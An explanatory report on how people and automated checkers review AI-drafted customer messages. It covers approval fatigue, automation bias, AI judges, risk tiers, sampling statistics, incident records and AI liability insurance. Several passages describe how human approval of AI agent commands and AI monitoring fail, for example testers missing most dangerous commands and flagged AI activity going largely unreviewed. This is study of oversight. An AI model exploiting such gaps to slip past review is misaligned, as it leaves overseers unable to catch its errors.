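Scores from simulations also depend on details that have little to do with the agent. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), a Qwen model made unauthorised changes to records in 32.0% of runs with one version of the simulated customer and in 10.4% with another. How a company sets up its agent also matters. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.717 for following company policy when a structured workflow guided it through each case, and 0.564 when it worked from general instructions.

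### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

The best field data on approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

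The 97% figure does not prove this. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Suppose a supervisor at the oven supplier reads 1,000 emails, 20 of which contain a false promise. She approves 98% whether she rejects exactly those 20 or rejects 20 at random, which on average would catch fewer than one of the false promises. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which emails were wrong.

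For comparison, Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read some things. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they have little reason to object to a routine command to list files.

Its experiment is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, put a clearly dangerous command into one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

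Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, which could matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies without evidence of bias used experts doing work that resembled their jobs. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

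A credit controller who will have to explain a mistaken waiver to her manager may well do better than 13.6%. It is still discouraging that fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, before fatigue could explain much. Those commands were meant to be obvious, and a wrong delivery date in a polite email is much harder to notice.

### Why people miss mistakes

Reviewers are more likely to leave an error alone if fixing it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Many approval screens add this kind of effort, because approving takes one click while rejecting requires a written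 reason. A company could make the two equally easy, or let the reviewer correct the draft on the same screen.

The effect of time pressure is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reviews earlier research and finds conflicting results, possibly because the effect depends on the task. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data suggests that volume matters, but reviewing many requests is different from working to a short deadline, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

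Reviewers can also check carefully but look for the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did and where they looked while completing programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A supervisor reviewing the bakery's email could make a similar mistake by confirming the name, the account number and the £60, then approving the waiver without asking whether finance had agreed to it.

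Giving reviewers more information about an AI agent's work does not necessarily help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they were shown the usual long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that measured only reviewing speed and staff satisfaction would have judged the new display a success without knowing whether it made reviews more accurate.

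People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to a wrong answer because of bad advice. Business reviewers may also introduce errors into correct drafts, as when a supervisor changes a correct dispatch date to the one she remembers. Companies rarely count such cases, so any measured catch rate makes review look slightly more effective than it is.

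None of these experiments involved reviewing a company's statements to its customers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks, and so provides little evidence about how people oversee AI at work.

### Do explanations, sources or warnings help?

Links to sources are the best-supported way to help reviewers catch errors. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. The model's answers came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. Participants were most accurate with sources alone when the model was wrong, and with both when it was right.

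The likely reason is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is true, while a source gives the reader something to check. The approval request for the bakery's waiver had this weakness, because its "reasoning" stated that finance had agreed. A link to finance's approval record, or an empty space where the link should be, would have been more useful. But some participants wrote that they found an answer more credible simply because it had sources. If reviewers are reassured by a link and never open it, a draft with an irrelevant link could be worse than one with no link.

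There is less evidence for marking the doubtful parts of a draft, though the idea is appealing. *U-Lens* (2026) cites several studies of highlighting phrases by how likely they are to be factual, including one on how this affects trust. A reviewer's trust is useful only if the text they trust is accurate. Highlighting also implies that the unmarked text is fine, but a confidently worded false promise might go unmarked.

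A related approach is *selective prediction*, in which an AI system gives an answer only when it is confident enough. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more real cases. If business reviewers reacted the same way, they might take the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. No known experiment has tested highlighting or selective prediction on drafts that contain commitments.

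### The World Economic Forum's remedies

The World Economic Forum's playbook on AI agents warns that human supervision can result in "performative rather than substantive review", because agents can do work too complex for the supervisor to evaluate and may act faster than anyone can review. Supervisors also get tired, may lack the expertise to judge a model's reasoning, and tend to defer to its recommendations.

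It suggests several remedies but reports no tests of them. They have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Remedy | How it might work at the oven supplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate approvers | A new person takes over the waiver queue every hour | No known trial |
| Calibration with known answers | The supplier adds emails with planted mistakes and tells reviewers afterwards what they missed | No known trial of whether this improves later reviews |
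| Fewer checkpoints | Staff read only messages with a promise or a large sum | Indirect: testers at Anthropic caught less after many requests |
| Show uncertainty | The screen marks a date that the records give only as an estimate | Related research on highlighting and selective prediction, but none on business drafts |
| Time limits for escalation | An unanswered request goes to a second approver | No known trial |

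Testers in Anthropic's data did better early in a session, which suggests rotating reviewers, but nobody has shown that an hour's rest restores the higher rate. Even at that rate, a reviewer would catch only about 17% of such commands. Rotation also loses context, because a reviewer who has read a customer's last three emails is more likely to notice that the fourth contradicts them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes putting known-bad outputs into the ordinary approval queue to see whether reviewers catch them. These calibration exercises are worth running even if they teach the reviewers nothing, because they measure the catch rate. The paper also proposes limiting each reviewer's workload in each risk tier and recording how long reviewers spend on a request and how often they overrule the system. A very short review time is a useful warning, since a supervisor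 who approves a two-page contract summary in four seconds hasn't read it. A long review time is weaker evidence that she has read it, because she may have been doing something else.

The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. If every test email offers a 90% discount, reviewers will learn to look for absurd discounts, and the measured rate won't show how often they catch a false claim that finance has approved £60. The system also has to stop the test emails from going out if a reviewer approves them.

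### What can automated checkers catch?

Because people miss so much, many companies have a second model check the first. What such a checker can find depends on what it compares the draft with:

- *The records.* The checker splits the draft into separate claims and looks for each one in the documents the company supplied. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes this as the mainstream method in 2026.
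- *Other versions of the draft.* The system writes the same answer several times and treats disagreement as a warning. This can expose a guess, but a model that misreads the contract in the same way every time will agree with itself.
- *Outside sources.* The checker looks each claim up in reference material. Liu and colleagues used four tools of this kind, which are useful for a claim about history but can't confirm the bakery's balance.
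- *Rules.* The checker asks whether the draft or conversation meets a list of requirements, as in CXBench.

If the record is wrong, all of these methods may approve a wrong draft.

Airbnb's audit compared GPT-4o with a group of human annotators by having both judge the same business notes under the same instructions. The annotators went through the notes three times, and the majority verdict counted.

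| Fault in the note | Checker | Share of faults found | Share of flagged notes that had the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue statement | GPT-4o | 73% | 41% |
| Untrue statement | People | 46% | 33% |
| Promise left out | GPT-4o | 58% | 39% |
| Promise left out | People | 33% | 33% |

The figures fit this reading if the checkers were looking for the errors, which Wu and colleagues imply but don't state. GPT-4o did better on every measure in the table and worked about 15 times faster. But it missed about two in five of the omitted promises, and most of its warnings were false alarms. There were few faults to find, probably about a dozen omitted promises, so one or two different verdicts would change the percentages noticeably.

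Both checkers correctly judged whether a note was missing a promise 96.5% of the time. A checker that approved every note without reading it would have been right about 97% of the time, because so few notes had this fault. A company choosing a checker should therefore ask vendors what share of faults it finds and what share of its warnings are justified, rather than relying on overall accuracy.

A stronger model has the same weakness in a milder form. In CXBench, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether agents had followed the required steps. On 120 runs that an expert also reviewed, it agreed with the expert 88% of the time and caught 89% of the failures the expert found. But because failures were common, these percentages correspond to 10 missed failures among the 33 runs it passed. The judge could do worse on new runs, because Yu and colleagues had used these 120 to improve its instructions.

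Finding where in a text the error lies is even harder. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people checked the same longer summaries for errors. One marked 176 passages and the other 154, and they often disagreed about which ones. GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked 85, and both models agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other. When told to be more lenient, the models marked more errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the AI company Vectara, also finds that both specially trained detectors and general models struggle to identify invented statements accurately.

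### Can a model check its own work?

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of bad drafts. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss exactly the same drafts, the second checker catches nothing the first missed, and 5% still get past.

A checker built on the model that wrote the draft is likely to miss some of that model's errors, because it learned from the same text and may find the same wrong statements plausible. If a drafting model changes a 90-day payment term to 30 days because 30 is usual, a copy of that model may accept the change for the same reason. Models also tend to give inflated scores to text resembling their own, according to earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues, who excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Including those verdicts reversed some comparisons between human and AI summaries.

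Using a newer model from the same developer may not solve this. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as judge, the two gave the same final verdict on 92% of runs. The result therefore doesn't depend much on which of the two is used, but their agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because both models come from OpenAI and some of the checks were fixed rules that no model could change.

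Even very different checkers can miss the same things. Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that hopes people will catch what its software misses should test whether they do.

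Access to the records may matter more than which model does the checking. *Counting the Bandages* had one Claude model review AI drafts of figures from company accounts, with a limit on how many lines of the accounts it could look up. It caught none of the 25 faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A model that only rereads a draft for plausibility is therefore a poor check on a balance, even if it is very capable.

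### Does sorting drafts improve the review?

The claim that tiers improve review by concentrating attention is an inference. No known study has compared two groups of reviewers with the same number of hours, one checking every business statement equally and the other checking a selected tier more thoroughly, to see which group let more errors reach customers.

Anthropic's data offers some indirect support for reviewing fewer items, because people who faced fewer requests caught more. The lookup experiment supports thorough checks too, since nine lookups caught every fault. But it also supports spreading attention across more items, because the first lookup raised the catch rate by 32 percentage points, while each later one added only about eight or nine.

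Suppose a reviewer has nine lookups and nine drafts. If she spends one lookup on each draft, she catches 32% of the errors across all nine. If she spends all nine on one draft, she catches every error in it and none in the others. The second approach prevents more loss only if that draft carries more than 32% of the total expected loss. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest a similar threshold. If a shorter queue raised a reviewer's catch rate from 5% to 17%, the drafts still in the queue would have to carry at least 29% of the expected loss (5 ÷ 17) for review to prevent as much loss as before.

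Promises could easily pass that test. If they make up a tenth of all drafts, contain errors as often as the rest, and cost ten times as much when wrong, they account for about 53% of the expected loss. If they cost only three times as much, they account for 25%, and the company would do better to check everything lightly. The test's thresholds come from coding commands and an AI reviewer, so the exact percentages mean little for a person reading emails. The more reliable conclusion is that tiering is worthwhile when losses are very uneven and the sorting finds the drafts whose errors would cost the most.

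The tier's name may also change how people review the drafts in it. In another test in *Counting the Bandages*, the researchers told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were faulty when the true rate was 30%. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate. Calling a tier "low risk" gives a reviewer much the same message. Human reviewers might react more or less strongly, but a company would be wise to tell its reviewers the measured error rate for each tier and keep it up to date.

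Sorting can also send reviewers far more drafts than they can read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These records come from AI research and development, where AI systems often make a first pass through the flags before a person sees any. If a customer-service company reviewed its top tier at that rate, people would read almost none of those drafts, and the company would rely mainly on the software that chose which ones they read.

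A company could run the missing comparison itself by planting 100 realistic mistakes among the drafts during a month of uniform review and another 100 during a month of tiered review, with the same reviewers and total hours. That would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 50%. The company should count the missed mistakes and also estimate the harm they would have caused, because a tiered scheme is supposed to miss more of the less harmful ones.

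## How does a draft end up in the wrong tier, and how is that found?

Reviewers can only catch mistakes in drafts that reach them. A draft is *misclassified* if it lands in a lower tier than its content and its reader call for, whether or not it contains an error. If the oven supplier releases a £400 credit without the approval it needs, the draft was misclassified even if the team leader would have agreed to the credit. Sometimes the software fails to detect a promise. Misclassification can also happen when the software works correctly, because somebody gives it a false answer or changes the draft or its reader after the tier is assigned.

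### Changes after the tier is assigned

The supplier's AI system writes an internal summary of the hotel's account that includes "Outage on 3 May resolved". The line is in the light tier because only staff will read it. The hotel's manager then asks when her contract renews, and an employee replies by forwarding the whole summary. The hotel now has a written statement that the fault is fixed, although the engineers have not found its cause.

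The control for this is *reclassification at release*. The mail system treats every outgoing message, including quoted text and attachments, as a new draft and assigns its tier based on who will actually receive it. The system cannot detect when an employee reads the summary aloud or sends a screenshot of it. The supplier should therefore word internal notes so that they do little harm if they leak, for example "Credit requested, not approved".

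A draft can also go wrong when someone edits it after approval. Suppose a team leader approves the sentence "We will credit £240 once you have paid the June invoice." The employee thinks it sounds cold and asks the AI system to make it friendlier. The new version, "Good news, we're crediting you £240!", drops the condition, but the screen still shows the email as approved.

Tying the approval to the exact text, as UT Austin's digest does, would have stopped that email. The digest should also cover the recipients and attachments, or the employee could send the hotel's approved credit to forty other hotels. However, correcting a comma also cancels the approval, and staff who have to wait another hour for a new one will look for a way to bypass the system. Showing the approver only what has changed would cut the second approval to a few seconds. Locking only the sentence with the promise would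 not be enough, because an employee could then add "As agreed, this applies every quarter" underneath.

A tool's use can also expand beyond what was approved. The supplier approves an AI system that summarises repair calls for its own engineers. In March the vendor adds a button that sends the summary to the customer, and support staff start using it. Nobody asks for a new approval because the supplier hasn't bought a new tool. The World Economic Forum calls this "silent scope creep" and recommends that the original risk classification specify which changes would take the tool outside its intended use. The supplier could have made its approval lapse as soon as the tool sent anything to a customer. The Forum similarly says that agents employees build for themselves need formal authorisation once they connect to company systems, work across teams or produce consequential outputs.

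*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), lists many changes less visible than a button that should prompt a company to reassess a system, including a new model version, different instructions or source documents, wider permissions, and a new country or group of customers. AIUC, which certifies AI agents, submitted the list in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one where the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. The supplier, for example, would have to test whether its repair summaries are fit for customers, but not whether calls are transcribed correctly.

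Renewed authorisation works only if somebody notices the change. If support staff copy the repair summaries into emails by hand, the tool's permissions and software don't change, so only the check on outgoing mail will find the new use.

### Staff who want to avoid the queue

Suppose a salesperson has to label each email "general information" or "pricing commitment" before sending it. General information goes out immediately, while pricing commitments wait up to two days for review. On the last afternoon of the quarter, she labels a five-year price promise as general information. A colleague whose limit is £50 gives a customer £90 as two credits of £45. Neither is necessarily being seriously dishonest, since both may believe that what they are promising is safe and the queue is a nuisance.

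*Independent sampling* addresses this. Somebody outside the sales team draws messages from the light tier and reclassifies them without seeing the original label, which might influence her. AIUC similarly recommends that a function independent of development and operation challenge the risk classification of high-risk AI systems. FINRA's proposed conditions on training and monitoring staff have a similar purpose.

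The results are more useful if the company breaks them down by team and by label. A cluster of credits between £45 and £50 suggests that staff are working around the limit. If most of the misclassified emails come from one team in the last week of each quarter, more training will probably help little, and the supplier should see whether it can approve prices in two hours instead of two days.

### A promise spread over several messages

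A café's new oven is late, and the owner asks the supplier's chatbot about hiring one. The chatbot sends three replies over two days:

- "Hire ovens cost £40 a day."
- "Customers don't pay for hire when a delay is our fault."
- "Your delivery is ten days late because of a problem at our warehouse."

The first reply gives a price, the second explains a policy and the third reports on an order. Together they mean the owner can have ten days' hire, worth £400, for free. A classifier that reads one reply at a time might flag the second, but it would not detect that £400 is at stake. The problem can be even harder to spot in a short answer. If the owner writes "So the hire is free?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, that's right", the draft contains no amount, date or verb that signals a promise.

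The supplier therefore needs to classify each new reply together with the messages before it, and have a reviewer read the whole thread when it goes into a higher tier. AIUC likewise recommends that monitoring of AI agents cover the sequence of actions and their consequences as well as the final output. A running list of what the company has told each customer would help, because the replies may be split between chat, email and phone. It would also show when several small credits add up to more than an employee is allowed to grant.

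A company may want to have an AI system summarise long threads to save the reviewer time, but that summary is also a draft. If it omits the sentence about delays, the reviewer will approve the final "Yes, that's right" without knowing what the customer had asked.

### What does a clean sample show?

Suppose the supplier draws 300 messages at random from its light tier and finds none that belonged in a higher one. The result is encouraging, but it proves less than most people would expect. If 1% of the whole tier were misclassified, the chance of drawing 300 messages without finding a single one would be:

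0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The supplier can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the tier is misclassified. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of messages checked, which here gives 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. If the tier contains 50,000 messages, up to about 500 could still be misclassified. The invented company that releases 1,800 drafts a day unread would reach 50,000 in less than six weeks.

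Finding one misclassified message in the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 messages. To lower the bound to 50 messages, the supplier would need to check a sample of about 3,000 and find none misclassified, which would take 150 hours at three minutes per message.

This arithmetic holds only if the person checking the sample recognises every misclassified message. If she recognises only 60% of them, there could be up to about 830 misclassified messages, instead of 500, even when she finds none in a sample of 300. The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole period, because 300 messages from one Friday afternoon support a conclusion only about that afternoon.

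A random sample is a poor way to find rare, expensive cases. Suppose five of the 50,000 messages promise a price for five years. A sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. The supplier could sample every month for two years and still have about an even chance of never seeing one.

It should also take *targeted samples* from places where costly promises are likely. These might include messages to its largest customers, messages that mention a period of years, credits just below an approval limit, and conversations shortly before a complaint or an underpaid invoice. If such a search returns 400 messages that include four of the five price promises, one person can find all four in 20 hours. She would have to read about 40,000 randomly chosen messages to expect the same result.

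A targeted sample cannot replace a random one, though. Its messages are chosen because they look suspicious, so its error rate is a poor guide to the rest of the tier, and it catches only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to search for. If the supplier finds a promise not to supply any other café in the same street in the random sample, it can add exclusivity to the next targeted search.

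### When should a tier change?

The World Economic Forum uses the term *promotion gate* for the evidence a company requires before giving an AI agent more freedom. The company sets the gate before launch and starts the agent with limited permissions. It widens them only if the agent has passed the required tests and been stable in live use, and the people responsible have signed a new approval. The Forum lets each organisation set its own thresholds.

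For drafts, the most useful evidence is how often reviewers had to correct something. A year without a wrong dispatch date reaching a customer may only show that the review was working. In the break-even formula, p × d × L > c, the correction rate is p × d, the share of drafts that contain an error and get corrected. Suppose reviewers have checked 3,000 messages with estimated dispatch dates and corrected none. By the same arithmetic as before, p × d is unlikely to be above 0.1%. If each review costs £4, it pays for itself only when a mistake would cost more than £4,000 (£4 ÷ 0.001). Few wrong dispatch dates cost that much, so the supplier has a good case for moving these messages to the light tier.

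However, reviewers who have stopped reading also correct nothing, so the supplier should first test for automation bias by planting some mistakes in the drafts. If the reviewers miss them, the supplier needs to fix the review before deciding whether to abolish it.

The Forum recommends recording test results against the exact system configuration that produced them, so 3,000 clean messages from last year's model shouldn't count in full towards a decision about this year's. It also recommends repeating the original tests at set intervals to check whether performance has slipped.

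Tightening a tier requires much less evidence than loosening one. The Forum's triggers for renewed authorisation include an incident, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour, and any change to its scope, tools, authority or context. A new country is one such change. A waiver that an English court might not enforce could bind the supplier in Ohio, so the first American customer is a reason to review the waiver tier even if the software has never made a mistake.

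The supplier can reasonably tighten a tier after one serious incident and relax it again if the incident turns out to be isolated, since a few weeks of extra checking do less harm than a second false promise. It should tighten review only for the kind of draft that went wrong, or its reviewers will have less attention for the next faulty draft.

### What belongs in an incident record?

In its submission to the FSB, AIUC proposes that financial institutions record AI incidents in a common format, and its list of fields works for other businesses with small changes. The first seven rows of the table use AIUC's fields, and the last three are additions for misclassified drafts. The entries describe the bakery's email about its late fee, with invented details.

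| What to record | Entry for the bakery's email |
|---|---|
| Source of the failure | The model turned a request into a decision, and the employee did not check it |
| Type of failure | Control failure: an internal line reached a customer without approval |
| Consequence | A loss of £60 |
| How and when somebody found it | The credit controller noticed an underpayment 12 days later |
| System version and suppliers involved | The summary tool, its model and its instructions on that date |
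| Control that prevented or limited the loss | None |
| Correction and result of reassessment | The supplier honours the waiver and now checks outgoing mail for credits |
| Tier given and tier needed | Light, as an internal note; approve, as an email to a customer |
| Exact text and recipients | The email as sent, with the summary it came from |
| What the customer did | Paid £1,180 instead of £1,240 |

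The last row matters because several legal claims depend on reliance.

AIUC also wants companies to record *near misses*, events that could reasonably have become incidents but did not. If the employee had phoned finance before writing to the bakery, the false line in the summary would have been a near miss, and recording it would have revealed the same fault in the software without costing the supplier £60. Staff are unlikely to report near misses if the form takes twenty minutes or reporting gets them into trouble, so a single button on the summary screen would probably collect more reports.

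As evidence, AIUC recommends logs of what the system received, retrieved, did and sent, along with any human approval. It advises against treating the model's own explanation as proof.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in companies buying outside assurance, which is a good reason for caution about its proposals on when to bring in an external assessor. That interest matters less for the incident fields, which any company can put in a spreadsheet. An incident record is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the first step should be to search for other drafts with the same fault. If a tool reported a request for a waiver as a decision in one summary, it has probably made the same mistake elsewhere.

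### Will insurance pay?

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that a policy's general wording could therefore cover losses involving AI unless something excluded them. Insurers are now adding exclusions and selling separate AI cover, so whether a false statement to a customer is insured depends on the policy's terms.

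The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Its *Exclusion* (2025), an optional form for 2026, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. That category includes defamation, so the exclusion could leave the oven supplier uninsured if its AI system falsely told customers that a courier had committed fraud. A broader form also excludes bodily injury and property damage. Neither form matters much for the bakery's waiver, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a purely financial loss of that kind.

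*Errors and omissions* (E&O) insurance is more relevant, since it covers financial losses that a company's mistakes cause to others. The US insurer Berkley has gone much further here. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces its "absolute" exclusion, intended for E&O and two other kinds of policy. The exclusion applies to claims arising from "promises, or agreements actually or allegedly made by a chatbot" and from communications created or distributed using AI, which would seem to include an email that an employee has read and approved. It also applies to claims about inadequate AI procedures or training. A company with this exclusion could therefore review every draft and still have no cover if one led to a claim.

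The exclusion may prove narrower in practice. Its definition of AI is long and technical, and Hunton Andrews Kurth, the law firm that wrote the commentary, expects disputes about what counts as AI. Courts generally interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer.

It is unclear how many policies contain such exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Other policies cover AI-related liabilities but limit the amount. A broker at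 Lockton gave the example of a $5 million policy that pays no more than $25,000 for them.

That example comes from a Financial Times report, reprinted as Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). Armilla, a Toronto company, arranges AI insurance that underwriters at Lloyd's of London provide. Its policy, launched in April 2025, covers legal costs and damages if a customer or another third party sues over an AI system's failure. It pays only if the insurer judges that the system performed worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, so a single mistake is not enough. Armilla said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had been judged to perform worse than expected.

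A chatbot performing at an expected accuracy of 95% still gives 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, and under the policy as described in 2025, none of them would trigger coverage. To show that accuracy had fallen, a company would also need sampling records from before and after the drop. Armilla (2026) describes a broader policy, with limits of up to $25 million, that covers third parties' financial losses from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". That wording suggests a single invented answer might now be enough for a claim, but it comes from a press release. A buyer should ask for the policy and get a written answer on whether it covers one false promise from a chatbot that is otherwise working normally.

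Other products cover different losses. *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* (Musselwhite, 2026) describes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, such as claims over AI-written marketing. This fills the gap that the new general liability exclusions leave, but it is unclear whether it would pay for a mistaken refund or discount. Munich Re also offers a policy with limits of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

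Binding commitments may be the hardest statements to insure. Many liability policies exclude obligations a company takes on by contract, and Armilla advises buyers to ask whether such an exclusion leaves their guarantees to customers uninsured. If the supplier's chatbot makes a binding sale of an oven at $1,200 below list price, an insurer could argue that the supplier has made a bad sale. A false statement about the oven that leads to a negligence claim fits liability insurance better, even if it costs the supplier the same amount. Small losses of either kind are unlikely to be worth claiming, since an award like the one against Air Canada would be below the excess on most commercial policies.

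Insurers increasingly ask applicants how they use AI, and Hunton warns that even careful answers may be out of date before the next renewal. If the supplier writes on its application in January that a person approves every credit, then moves credits under £20 to the light tier in March, it should ask its broker whether the insurer needs to know.
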